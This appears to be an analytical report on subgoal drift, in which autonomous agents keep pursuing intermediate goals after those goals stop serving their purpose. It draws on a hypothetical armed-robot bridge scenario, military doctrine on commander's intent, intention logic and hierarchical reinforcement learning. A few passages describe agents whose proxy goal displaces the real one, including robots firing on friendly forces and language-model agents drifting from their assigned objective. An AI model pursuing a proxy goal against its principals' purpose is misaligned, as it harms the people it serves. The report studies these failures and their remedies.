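# Subgoal drift: when autonomous agents replan locally and lose the purpose of their task

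## How a subgoal can outlive its purpose

An agent with a large task, whether a person, a military unit or a computer program, usually breaks it into smaller ones. Subgoal drift occurs when circumstances change and the agent keeps pursuing one of these smaller tasks, sometimes by new methods, after it has stopped serving the larger one. Armies have dealt with this problem in human subordinates for well over a century and have written doctrine about it. It now also concerns the designers of autonomous systems, because some machines revise their own plans during a mission, some of them carry weapons, and an enemy can cut them off from the people who gave the orders.

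### The bridge

In a hypothetical case, a brigade moves into a river valley to protect the villages there. Its staff plan to bring in supplies by convoy over the valley's main bridge, and they order a group of armed ground robots to hold the bridge until the convoy has crossed. The robots choose their own firing positions, and unarmed robot vehicles bring them ammunition and batteries along a farm track. Six hours later, scouts find mines on the road to the bridge, so the staff send the convoy to a ford twenty kilometres upstream and order the robots to withdraw. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so the order never arrives and the robots keep fighting for a bridge the convoy no longer needs. When shellfire closes the farm track, the route-planning software sends the supply vehicles along the next safest road, which runs through one of the villages. Enemy drones follow the vehicles in and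 attack them between the houses.

The machines are all working. The robots are carrying out the last order they received, and the software found the safest road on its map.

A *subgoal* is an intermediate result that someone assigns or chooses because they expect it to serve a higher one, which is its *purpose*. Holding the bridge was a subgoal, and its purpose was the convoy's passage. The convoy's passage in turn served the safety of the villages, so the same result can be both a purpose and a subgoal. The division of the brigade's task into these parts is a *decomposition*. *Local replanning* means changing how an agent pursues a subgoal without reconsidering whether the subgoal still serves its purpose. The search for a new supply road was local replanning because the software compared roads but never compared holding the bridge with leaving it.

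Most pieces of the story already exist separately. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, puts the number of frontline missions by Ukrainian ground robots at more than 100,000 by 20 August 2026, most of them supply runs and evacuations. In November, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, described a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering, along a route that troops had scanned beforehand. The bridge has a counterpart in a position that a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun held for 45 days in 2025 in place of infantry, according to ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025). But operators controlled that robot from a shelter, and Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) adds that drones continuously watched the position, a contested intersection. If the Ukrainian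 command had no longer needed to hold the intersection, someone could have told the operators, whereas the bridge robots have no operators.

### What the order leaves out

The order to hold the bridge made sense because the staff assumed that the convoy would come this way, that the enemy would try to stop it at the river, that the farm track would stay open, and that the brigade could call the robots off. A subgoal serves its purpose when achieving it makes that purpose more likely to be achieved, and the judgment that it does is reliable only while its assumptions hold. Once the convoy turns towards the ford, holding the bridge no longer helps it get through.

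Every decomposition rests on assumptions of this kind, and they tend to stay with whoever made them, because dividing a task saves effort by letting each subordinate work on one part without knowing the whole plan. The robots are told to "hold the bridge" without being told that a convoy is coming that way. Someone at headquarters may well notice that the convoy is no longer coming, but the robots' instructions have no place for that news.

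The gap is wide with present machines. Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that fielded autonomous systems need a rigid mission plan from a human and cannot modify their tasks when the mission changes. Longer chains of delegation would widen the gap. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) envisage a machine that receives part of a mission, breaks it up and hands the pieces to other machines. Each such step adds new assumptions, and the later ones may not come from a human who could remember them.

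### Three failures

The bridge story runs two failures together, and a longer version of it would show a third.

One is a *lapsed purpose*, where the agent keeps pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. Someone may have achieved the purpose by other means, the command may have given it up, or the subgoal may have stopped contributing to it, as in the robots' fight at the bridge after the sixth hour.

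The supply run through the village is a case of *harmful means*, and it would be one even if the convoy were still on its way to the bridge. The subgoal would then be sound, because the robots would be right to hold the bridge and would still need ammunition. The repair to the plan would still be at fault, because their new way of getting ammunition damages what the whole operation was for.

*Displacement* is slower, and happens when the subgoal replaces the purpose as the agent's aim. Suppose the robots stay at the bridge for months, and engineers update their software after each week's fighting, measuring success by hours of possession. At first, possession is a convenient stand-in for keeping the road open to convoys. After enough updates, the robots may do whatever prolongs possession, including firing on a friendly column whose crossing would draw an attack.

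The three cases can look alike, since in each of them robots are fighting hard at a bridge to nobody's benefit. One way to tell them apart is by their remedies. Where the purpose has lapsed, the robots need to learn that the convoy has gone to the ford, and their instructions need to link that fact to the order to hold the bridge. Where the means are harmful, the convoy's location is irrelevant, and the route planner needs a penalty for driving through villages. Neither remedy fixes displacement, because robots that aim to hold the bridge for its own sake could receive complete and accurate news about the convoy and still stay. Seeing robots ignore the news once may not be enough to identify displacement, since robots that never had a link between convoy and bridge would ignore it too. To show displacement, an observer has to find that the agent once responded to the purpose and later stopped.

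Subgoal drift is different from two ordinary kinds of failure. If the bridge could never have borne the weight of the trucks, the order to hold it was a mistake from the start. That is a badly specified task, whereas drift requires a time when the subgoal did serve its purpose. If the enemy drives the robots off while the convoy is still approaching, the robots have failed at a subgoal that was worth achieving. Either failure could leave the same wreckage as drift, so the outcome of a mission is a poor guide to what went wrong.

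### Why the robots have to replan

The simplest protection would be to forbid the robots to change anything without permission, but this works only while someone can answer their requests. Corbett explains that jamming severs the control link between a drone and its operator, and that nearly all current systems depend on this link for navigation, target guidance or camera use. Drone units have responded by using fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam from a distance but which ties the drone to a physical line.

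Links also fail for reasons unrelated to the enemy. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones that relied on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, began to lose their connections above 160 kilometres per hour. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), the threshold had fallen to between 60 and 80 by the next day, and several operations had already failed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two US officials and a Western official traced the restriction to an order from inside the White House. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. The drones' designers probably could not have planned for a political quarrel between allies.

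A robot that loses contact can stop, continue with its plan, or change the plan. If it stops, it gives up the bridge, and if it continues unchanged, it sends the supply vehicles down a track under shellfire. Some freedom to replan is therefore part of the reason for using an autonomous machine, but it is difficult to give the robot that freedom without it losing the purpose of its task.

Hepworth and colleagues offer a fictional case in which this goes well. A robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery under orders to stay concealed and to consult the commander before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the way round adds 7 per cent, and the request for approval does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander has told it what the journey is for, and the commander approves when the message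 finally arrives. The case is easier than the bridge in one respect. The soldier is on board and the vehicle receives the soldier's vital signs throughout, so it can measure what matters to its purpose, while the bridge robots cannot see the convoy they are serving.

### Commander's intent

An old military idea, *commander's intent*, addresses the case of the wounded soldier. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as a clear, concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which helps subordinates achieve the commander's results without further orders, even when events depart from the plan. It should be no longer than a short paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels above. Separately, every task in an order states who, what, when, where and why, with particular emphasis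 on the "why".

Armies began to give subordinates an objective and leave the means to them because a battle could change before new orders arrived. Ryan (1997), in *Initiative and Intent*, traces the change to the eighteenth century, when forces began to spread out and move faster, and commanders had to leave more decisions to subordinates. After the defeat at Jena, Prussian reformers concluded that the officer on the spot often understood the battle better than the general staff. Under US Army regulations of 1905, commanders were to avoid detailed instructions where the situation might change before an order arrived, and to stress the object while leaving the means open. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* gives the same reason: once a commander has issued the order, contact may break completely until the next lull in the fighting.

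If the bridge robots were told to "hold the bridge so that the convoy can cross", any sign that the convoy had gone elsewhere would count against staying. In some theories of rational agents, an agent may likewise drop a goal as irrelevant once it believes the reason for it is false. But knowing the reason for holding the bridge would not have kept the supply vehicles out of the village. The robots would also have needed to know the brigade's broader purpose, which was to protect the villages.

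Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, describes how soldiers adapting a plan use intent by asking themselves whether the new version still supports what the commander wanted overall. Holder also found that a statement of intent is not enough for people or robots without a good deal of background knowledge. In an earlier collection of 97 statements that Holder cites, lengths ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many statements ignored the doctrine on what they should contain.

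Corbett proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent to use when jamming isolates them. In the example, reconnaissance drones that lose contact with their operators carry out tasks loaded before take-off. They visit a list of areas in order, look for the enemy equipment on a target list, and fly back towards the operator until they can transmit what they found. Corbett considers these "key tasks" the most important part of intent for this use because they are the easiest to turn into machine instructions. The scheme would keep drones useful under jamming, but key tasks are subgoals. Army doctrine has commanders attach a purpose to each one so that subordinates can judge when to depart from it. Corbett's drones have no such purpose to consult, so they would search the same areas in the same order even if the artillery waiting for their coordinates had moved away.

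### Leaving too early

Robots that are given a reason to leave the bridge may misjudge whether it applies. Suppose the convoy is only late. The robots are out of contact, have seen no trucks for six hours, and infer that the staff have changed the route. They withdraw, the enemy takes the bridge, and the convoy arrives an hour later. This is the opposite error, dropping a subgoal that somebody still needed. Even if the robots were right about the convoy, withdrawing could still be a mistake if the fight at the bridge was also keeping enemy troops away from the ford.

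A rule that makes one error rarer generally makes the other more common. Suppose that losing the bridge while the convoy needs it would be nine times as harmful as fighting for it needlessly. If *p* is the probability that the convoy has gone elsewhere, the expected harm is *p* from staying and 9(1 − *p*) from leaving. These are equal at *p* = 0.9, so the robots should leave only when they are more than 90 per cent sure that the convoy has gone elsewhere. If supplying them through the village triples the harm of staying, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. Better information about the convoy would reduce both errors, but jamming keeps the robots from getting it. A capable enemy could also exploit the threshold by delaying the convoy until the robots wrongly conclude that it has gone elsewhere.

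The US Army asks its soldiers to make a similar comparison. Before they depart from an order, they are to consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and to contact the commander if time permits. When in doubt over a fleeting opportunity, they should act, so long as they stay within the commander's intent. This guidance deliberately favours initiative, and it assumes the Army has trained them to use judgement. It is far from obvious that the designer of an armed robot should favour initiative too.

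### Kinds of evidence

To classify a real incident, an investigator has to know why the subgoal was set, when that reason stopped applying, and what information the agent had by then. The available kinds of evidence differ mostly in how much of this they provide.

Formal theory stipulates the conditions an agent faces, so it can establish what a rational agent should do under them, but not how often real agents fall short. In experiments with planning programs, researchers deliberately disrupt a plan at a known time and compare the effort of repairing it with the effort of replacing it. Simulated combat pilots can expose their internal lists of goals, so an observer may find an obsolete goal still active, though only in simulated fighting. Researchers can run a language-model agent through the same task many times and measure its goal drift, which is its tendency to depart from its assigned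 objective over time, but they have to infer its aims from what it writes and does.

In studies of human officers, the person who wrote the order can judge whether a subordinate's response matched it, but these studies are usually small. Military history involves real stakes and, in the better-documented cases, includes the orders themselves. But historians tend to write about the disasters, so their accounts don't show how often such failures occur. Records of deployed machines come closest to the situation at the bridge, but armies publish few of them, and in many of the missions described, a human operator was still on the link. Tests of safeguards can show whether a check catches the lapses its designers thought to stage.

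## When a rational agent should drop a subgoal

If the bridge robots reconsidered every few minutes whether the bridge was worth holding, they would fight badly, and the convoy's drivers could not count on finding them there. Some persistence is rational, but it is hard to distinguish from persistence that no longer serves a purpose. The philosopher Michael Bratman worked on this question in the 1980s, and computer scientists then formalized parts of his account in logic and used parts of it in experiments.

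### Why intentions resist reconsideration

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening no longer weighs whether to go. They plan how to reach the airport and turn down invitations that would make them miss the flight. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons for deciding in advance. An agent may have little time to think when it has to act, and both its own later plans and other people's plans depend on it doing what it decided. An intention that the agent kept reconsidering would help with neither. It can therefore be reasonable for an agent to carry out an intention that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered.

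An agent that learns it cannot do what it intended has to reconsider. A further reason in favour of the plan normally changes nothing. Cases between these are harder, as when someone arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering would take time and might upset other arrangements, so it is worthwhile only if the person would change their mind and the benefit would outweigh the time and disruption. Nobody can work that out every time, so people rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run results. But when changing course would obviously be worthwhile, the agent must reconsider whatever its habits are, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement.

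A human commander who heard that the convoy had gone to the ford would probably find it obvious that he should leave the bridge, even though he could still hold it. Bratman conjectures that the designer of a machine has more latitude and can install whichever policy works best in the long run, without the exception for obvious cases. That might suit a robot whose judgement an enemy can manipulate, but the robot would also keep holding the bridge despite overwhelming evidence that it should leave.

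Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, objects that Bratman's account favours persistence. In Makowski's view, Bratman focuses on the costs of reconsidering and says little about the agent's surroundings, although people in unstable surroundings often abandon plans without reconsidering them. Makowski would make flexibility a norm of good planning alongside stability. The objection matters on a battlefield, but a general call for flexibility does not specify which changes should end which goals.

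### The irrelevance condition

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, made the conditions for dropping a goal explicit. They built their account on the *persistent goal*, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define in a slightly revised form:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p)]

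Here ◇p means that p is true now or will be later, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. In words, agent x believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. For a robot, believing something can simply mean storing it as true and acting on it. The extra term q is the agent's reason for having the goal, which this report calls the *irrelevance condition*.

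At the bridge, p could be "the robots have held the bridge until the brigade released them", and q could be "the convoy will cross here". The robots then keep their goal until they believe that the brigade has released them, that they can no longer hold out, or that the convoy will not cross here. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call the version without q "fanatical" commitment and the version with q "relativized".

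The formula guarantees that an agent keeps its goal until it comes to hold one of the three beliefs, but not that it drops the goal then. Levesque and colleagues also assume that an agent's goals are consistent with its beliefs, so robots that believe they cannot hold the bridge must drop that goal. There is no matching rule for q, so the robots could believe that the convoy had gone to the ford, keep fighting, and still satisfy the definition.

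*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter rule. It treats the preconditions of an intended action as assumptions, and an agent may not intend the action while believing that its preconditions will fail. In the paper's example, a household robot plans to buy ingredients and cook dinner on the assumption that guests are coming. When it learns that they are not, it should drop both intentions. Dropping one intention can also remove the grounds for others, which should then be dropped too. In the bridge example, the supply runs should stop when the fight they support ends.

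Doubt about q does not release the agent from its goal under either rule. The definition refers to BEL(x, ¬q), the belief that q is false, and an agent that has merely stopped believing q does not hold that belief. Robots that have lost track of the convoy therefore keep their goal. The definition also has no degrees of belief, so a designer has to decide how much evidence counts as believing that the convoy has gone elsewhere, as with the 90 per cent threshold worked out earlier for the bridge.

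Much also depends on what the designer uses as q. Levesque and colleagues usually use a higher goal, writing PGOAL(x, p, GOAL(x, r)) for a commitment to p as a subgoal of r. Suppose r is "the convoy reaches the villages". The robots could then leave the bridge on learning that the convoy had arrived or that the brigade had called off the operation. But they would have to stay if the convoy was diverted to the ford, since everyone still wants it to reach the villages. To cover the diversion, q has to state the assumption behind the subgoal, that the convoy will cross at the bridge. This q can be too narrow, however. If the fight at the bridge also keeps enemy troops away from the ford, the robots have a second reason to stay, and q should become false only when both reasons have failed.

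We can now locate the fault in a case of subgoal drift. If the order was simply "hold the bridge", q is missing, so news of the diversion would not affect the robots' goal even if it reached them. Alternatively, the robots may store q but not monitor it. For example, they might use a scout's report of mines on the approach road only to plan their own movements, because nobody programmed them to infer from a mined road that the convoy would be diverted.

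In the remaining case, the robots store and monitor q but are wrong about it. Jamming blocks the withdrawal order, or the enemy imitates the convoy's radio traffic, and the robots keep believing the trucks are coming. They are doing what the definition requires of a rational agent, but this is still subgoal drift. Better reasoning would not necessarily have prevented it, because the robots needed better information.

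The irrelevance condition does not help with the supply run through the village, because q could be true throughout. Van Zee and colleagues run into a similar difficulty. Their robot cannot afford both food and cleaning equipment, but its plan to buy both can pass the coherence test if robbing a bank between the purchases is one of its available actions. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote, without developing the idea, that it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one. A robot that ranked the villagers' safety above the bridge could use such a rule.

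### Goals that a team shares

Levesque and colleagues illustrate shared goals with a convoy of two drivers. One leads the other, who does not know the way home, and each intends to play their part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that they don't know where the follower lives either, nothing in this arrangement stops the leader from speeding away. Even if both drivers are considerate, they can get separated, because the follower may mistake an ordinary turn for a sign that the leader has given up.

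A *joint persistent goal* is meant to hold such a team together. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), who built the idea into a program called STEAM for teams of simulated pilots, writes it as JPG(team, p, q). It holds when three conditions are met:

- The members mutually believe that p is currently false. Mutual belief means that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on.
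- They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a *weak goal*.

A team member with a weak goal to achieve p is either still pursuing p or has privately discovered that p is finished, impossible or pointless. A member who discovers this takes on a new commitment to make it known to the rest of the team.

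In the 1990 definition by Levesque and colleagues, this duty to tell the others arises only when a member learns that the goal is achieved or impossible. Tambe's statement of the theory adds the case where the goal has become irrelevant. The bridge example depends on this addition, because the robots can still hold the bridge but no longer have a reason to. The officer who diverts the convoy must therefore tell the robots. One failed transmission does not end this duty, so the staff should keep trying, perhaps by sending a vehicle with the message. Once the robots receive it, they can drop the goal and need only acknowledge the message to the staff.

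Members that only suspect the goal has lapsed must carry on. Levesque and colleagues argue that a member working on a futile goal can rely on its partners to tell it eventually, and that a team whose members quit on suspicion would fall apart. Both arguments are reasonable when messages get through, but Levesque and colleagues assume that the team can always reach mutual belief, and they expressly set aside cases in which communication is impossible. Under jamming, the robots can no longer rely on anyone to tell them that the goal is futile. The second argument still has some force, since robots that left at the first silence would desert every convoy that was running late.

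### How often to reconsider

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent with a filter that screens out any new option that conflicts with an existing plan, unless the option meets an override condition. Withdrawing conflicts with holding the bridge, so robots built this way would never consider it unless their designer had listed something like a diverted convoy as an override condition. Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* if a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan and *bold* if it continues with the plan anyway.

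An agent should reconsider a subgoal in some cases and keep it without further thought in others. Bratman and colleagues imagine a repair robot, Rosie, that arrives at a faulty computer terminal with a replacement picture tube. If someone has only turned the contrast down, briefly reconsidering the replacement saves an expensive part. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may lose more time comparing repair with replacement than the better choice would save. Making Rosie less likely to waste time this way also makes it more likely to miss a change worth making. Bratman and colleagues consider it impossible to build an agent that never makes either mistake.

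The right balance between commitment and reconsideration is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated grid for studying it, on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare degrees of commitment. Its bold agent finished the current plan before reconsidering, while its cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. An agent's effectiveness was its score as a fraction of the score available.

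The bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent did better because it noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. The bold agent could keep walking towards a hole that was no longer there, which is a small and harmless case of subgoal drift.

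In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and earned extra points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. The experiment crossed 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one. Its lead grew as the world sped up, then shrank, and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack attributes this pattern to two competing effects. In a faster world, an agent loses more by spending time thinking, but it also loses more from each missed opportunity.

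Pollack never found the cautious agent ahead, so the results of the two experiments differ on whether a cautious agent does better than a bold one in fast-changing worlds. The experiments used different versions of the game and somewhat different forms of commitment, so the speed at which the cautious agent starts to do better, if it ever does, probably depends on the set-up. In both, the bold agent lost at least some of its advantage when the world changed quickly enough.

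The best interval between checks depends on the loss from each check, *c*, the loss from each hour of needless fighting, *h*, and the average number of times an hour that the reason for the subgoal fails, *λ*. If the robots check every *T* hours, the loss from checking is *c*/*T* per hour. When the reason fails, they find out on average *T*/2 hours later, which adds a loss of about *λhT*/2 per hour as long as failures are rare. The total loss is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λh*). If the loss is 1 unit for a check and 4 for a needless hour, and the staff divert a convoy about once in 50 hours, the robots should check every 5 hours. If diversions become four times as frequent, they should check every 2.5 hours.

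A fixed interval is still crude, because conditions can change during a mission. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later developed policies that let the agent decide when to reconsider while it is running. At each point, it compares the expected value of thinking again with that of acting, so it can reconsider more often when conditions are changing quickly. In their tests, one such policy did better than earlier approaches.

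### Finding out that the reason has failed

These policies control how often an agent thinks. The robots at the bridge could compare "the convoy is coming" with "the convoy has gone to the ford" in almost no time, but they lack the evidence to choose between them. An agent in Tileworld can perceive changes on the grid, and filling a hole earns points in its own right, whereas the bridge is worth holding only because of trucks that the robots cannot see. The calculation of the best interval has the same limitation because it assumes that every check reveals the truth. If jamming blocks every source of news about the convoy, checking more often does not help.

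The definition of a persistent goal assumes that the agent already has q, the reason for the subgoal, and a belief about it. Whoever sets the subgoal must first record the reason, as commanders do when they add the "why" to a human subordinate's task. The robots' software must also be able to represent the reason. A robot with a detailed map of the river but no way to describe a convoy could store the sentence "the convoy will cross here" without being able to connect it to anything its cameras detect. Finally, if the reason fails, some sign of that must reach the robots in time.

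Where no such sign can reach them, a designer can tie the goal to something they can observe. Levesque and colleagues mention that q may include an expiry date. If the order to hold the bridge lapses at 6 p.m. unless the staff renew it, the robots and the staff can both tell from a clock that it has lapsed, even with the radio jammed. But the jamming would also block a renewal, so a convoy delayed until 7 p.m. would find the bridge undefended.

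## Hierarchical reinforcement learning: why good subtask policies can add up to a bad whole

In the logical theories, an agent stores the reason for its goal as a sentence that it can stop believing. Many robots that learn their behaviour store no such reason and only have a number to maximise, called a reward. When a designer divides a task between several learning programs, each may get a different reward, and all of them can earn high rewards while the task fails.

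In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step it observes its current state, takes an action, receives a reward and ends up in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. If a robot loses a point for every step it takes before reaching its charger, the policy with the highest value takes the shortest route.

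### Rewards for reaching subgoals

Long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error, because a robot that starts by acting at random may rarely reach the goal and so has little to learn from. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the work between a high-level policy, which chooses a subgoal such as a position for the robot's gripper, and a low-level policy, which chooses the movements that take the gripper there. When the low-level policy reaches the subgoal or runs out of attempts, the high-level policy chooses the next one.

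*MGHRL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for a simulated robot arm. Its low-level policy receives a reward of 0 for reaching the subgoal and −1 otherwise, whether or not the arm succeeds at the whole task. This separation lets one low-level policy serve many tasks, because moving a gripper to a given point is the same skill whether the arm is pushing a box or sliding a puck. On new pushing tasks the system succeeded 76 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for a leading method without a hierarchy. On sliding tasks the figures were 36 and 5 per cent, but the other method did slightly better at picking up a box.

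Other designs also tie the low level's reward to the subgoal alone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) describes methods that reward the low level for being close to the subgoal, moving in the right direction, or reaching it in as few steps as possible. If the subgoal stops serving the larger task halfway through, the low-level policy still earns its reward by finishing. Only the high level can cancel the subgoal, and it usually does not choose again until the low level has finished or used up its attempts.

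### The nearest door

Even if nothing changes during the task, combining the best policy for each part may not give the best policy for the whole. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside. Door A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while door B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. If the designer rewards speed in the "leave the room" subtask, the robot takes door A and reaches the goal in 13 steps, instead of the 9 it would have needed through door B.

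Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, named the two standards. A policy is *recursively optimal* if its policy for each subtask is the best by that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Leaving by door A is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

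The designer can remove the difference by adding the right value for each exit to the subtask's reward. The robot loses one point per step, so door A should get a value of −10 and door B a value of −4. The robot then compares −3 − 10 = −13 with −5 − 4 = −9 and takes door B. But finding these values requires knowing what happens after the subtask ends. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm that starts from guesses and corrects them by repeatedly solving the whole hierarchy, which is not always faster than solving the undivided problem. In practice, Dietterich gave every acceptable exit a value of 0 and every unacceptable one a fixed penalty such as −100. This keeps a robot away from bad exits, but two acceptable doors get the same value even when one is better.

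Designers accept recursive optimality because it lets them solve a subtask once, without regard to its context, and reuse the solution elsewhere. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions a compromise in which the designer gives the subtask selected facts about the wider task, such as the final destination. These facts help a learned policy in roughly the way that knowing the reason for an order helps a soldier. They also have a similar drawback, because the policy then has more to learn.

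A small mistake in defining a subtask can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal, which is worse than a detour. In Dietterich's example, a robot has to go from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. Suppose the right-hand room's subtask is complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back out, re-enters, and repeats this forever, completing subtasks without reaching the goal.

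### When a faster subtask makes things worse

Gürtler and colleagues found cases where improvement at the low level harmed performance on the whole task. They tested Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), an established method whose low level learns to reach each subgoal as quickly as possible. In one simulation, a ship has to pass a drawbridge as soon as it opens. The ship cannot brake, and if it arrives early it hits the bridge and loses its momentum. Once the low level had become fast, the high level could no longer fill the waiting time with the limited number of subgoals it was allowed, and the ship kept arriving at the wrong moment. In a simulated tennis task, HAC learned to return a few balls, then got worse after about 1.5 million steps because its low level had become too quick for the high level to time the stroke.

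In their own method, HiTS, the high level specifies both the subgoal and when the low level should reach it. In a task where the agent had to catch a moving platform, HiTS succeeded about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for HAC.

"Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals" also tested HAC with a clock time added to its subgoals and nothing else changed, and this version did worse than plain HAC. When the agent missed the time, it kept pursuing a subgoal it could no longer achieve until its budget of actions ran out. HiTS hands control back to the high level when the time is up. Likewise, an expiry date on the order to hold the bridge would have to end the order, not just mark a missed deadline.

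### The interruption rule

If running a subtask to its end is the trouble, the agent could reconsider along the way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, worked out when this is guaranteed to help. They call a course of action that lasts for some time an *option*, and define it by three things:

- the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy to follow while it lasts;
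- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A robot's option for docking with its charger could start wherever the charger is in sight and end when the robot has docked or lost sight of it. A designer can also make an option end after a fixed time.

Suppose an agent has a policy *μ* for choosing among options, and it is in state *s*, partway through option *o*. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the reward it can expect if it finishes *o* and then follows *μ*. Let *V*(*s*) be the reward it can expect if it drops *o* now and lets *μ* choose afresh. The rule is to interrupt the option whenever

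*Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*).

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent following this rule does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes its options, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting. The proof begins with an agent that interrupts once and then goes back to always finishing its options. This agent does no worse than before, because it switches only when switching is worth more. The same argument applies to each further interruption.

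Interrupting options can bring a large gain for little extra computation. In one example, a simulated robot travelled between landmarks using options that each led to one landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark, and 474 when it could interrupt an option and cut the corner. The best possible route took 425 steps.

Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, tested the rule on a simulated reconnaissance task. An aircraft had to observe as many sites as possible and return home before its fuel ran out. It earned nothing for visiting a site under cloud, and the cloud cover at each site changed at random. Using options such as "fly to this site" reduced the problem from about 24 billion combinations to fewer than a million. Over 100 simulated missions, an agent that could interrupt a flight earned significantly more than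 one that completed every flight it began.

The planner that recomputed the best tour every time the weather changed performed worst. It had the right purpose and replanned as often as needed, but each new plan assumed that the weather would not change again. The other two agents had information about how often the weather at each site tended to change.

### Values from an earlier world

The experimenters supplied that knowledge by giving the agents a correct model of the weather. The theorem likewise assumes that *Q* and *V* are correct for the world the agent is in. If conditions change in a way the model leaves out, the agent can apply the rule perfectly and still make the wrong choice.

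Suppose the robot in the two-door room now starts with the right exit values. After it has taken 3 of the 5 steps to door B, a roof fall outside lengthens the route between that door and the goal from 4 steps to 20. The robot should turn back, because going on will now take 2 + 20 = 22 steps, while returning to door A would take 6 + 10 = 16. But although it compares the two routes at every step, it continues each time because its stored values still put the route through door B at 2 + 4 = 6 steps. Checking more often would not help, and a stored value that was wrong in the other direction would make the robot abandon a good route.

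The robots at the bridge would have a worse version of this problem if the state they observe did not include the convoy. Holding the bridge would then have the same value whether or not the convoy was coming, so the diversion could not trigger the interruption rule.

Interruption also requires more learning. Dietterich points out that a high-level policy normally needs values only for the states where a subtask can start or end. To interrupt a subtask partway through, it also needs values for the states in between, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. For a task with no natural end, such as guard duty, a designer may prefer to maximise the average reward per step. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption method to that case.

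### Choosing again at every step

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two losses that arise when an agent runs each subtask to its end. The agent loses something by not reconsidering while it acts. It loses something else because it learned its high-level policy on the assumption that it would not reconsider, and so learned the wrong choices. They constructed a small grid world in which both losses are visible. The figures are the expected number of steps to the goal:

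| High-level policy | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Trained to choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the agent reconsider saves one step, and training it for reconsideration saves three more. The worst result, 14 steps, comes from a policy that relies on frequent correction and does not get it. Military systems could face the same risk. If headquarters acts as the high level and the robots train with a working radio link, jamming could leave them with a policy that depends on corrections they no longer receive.

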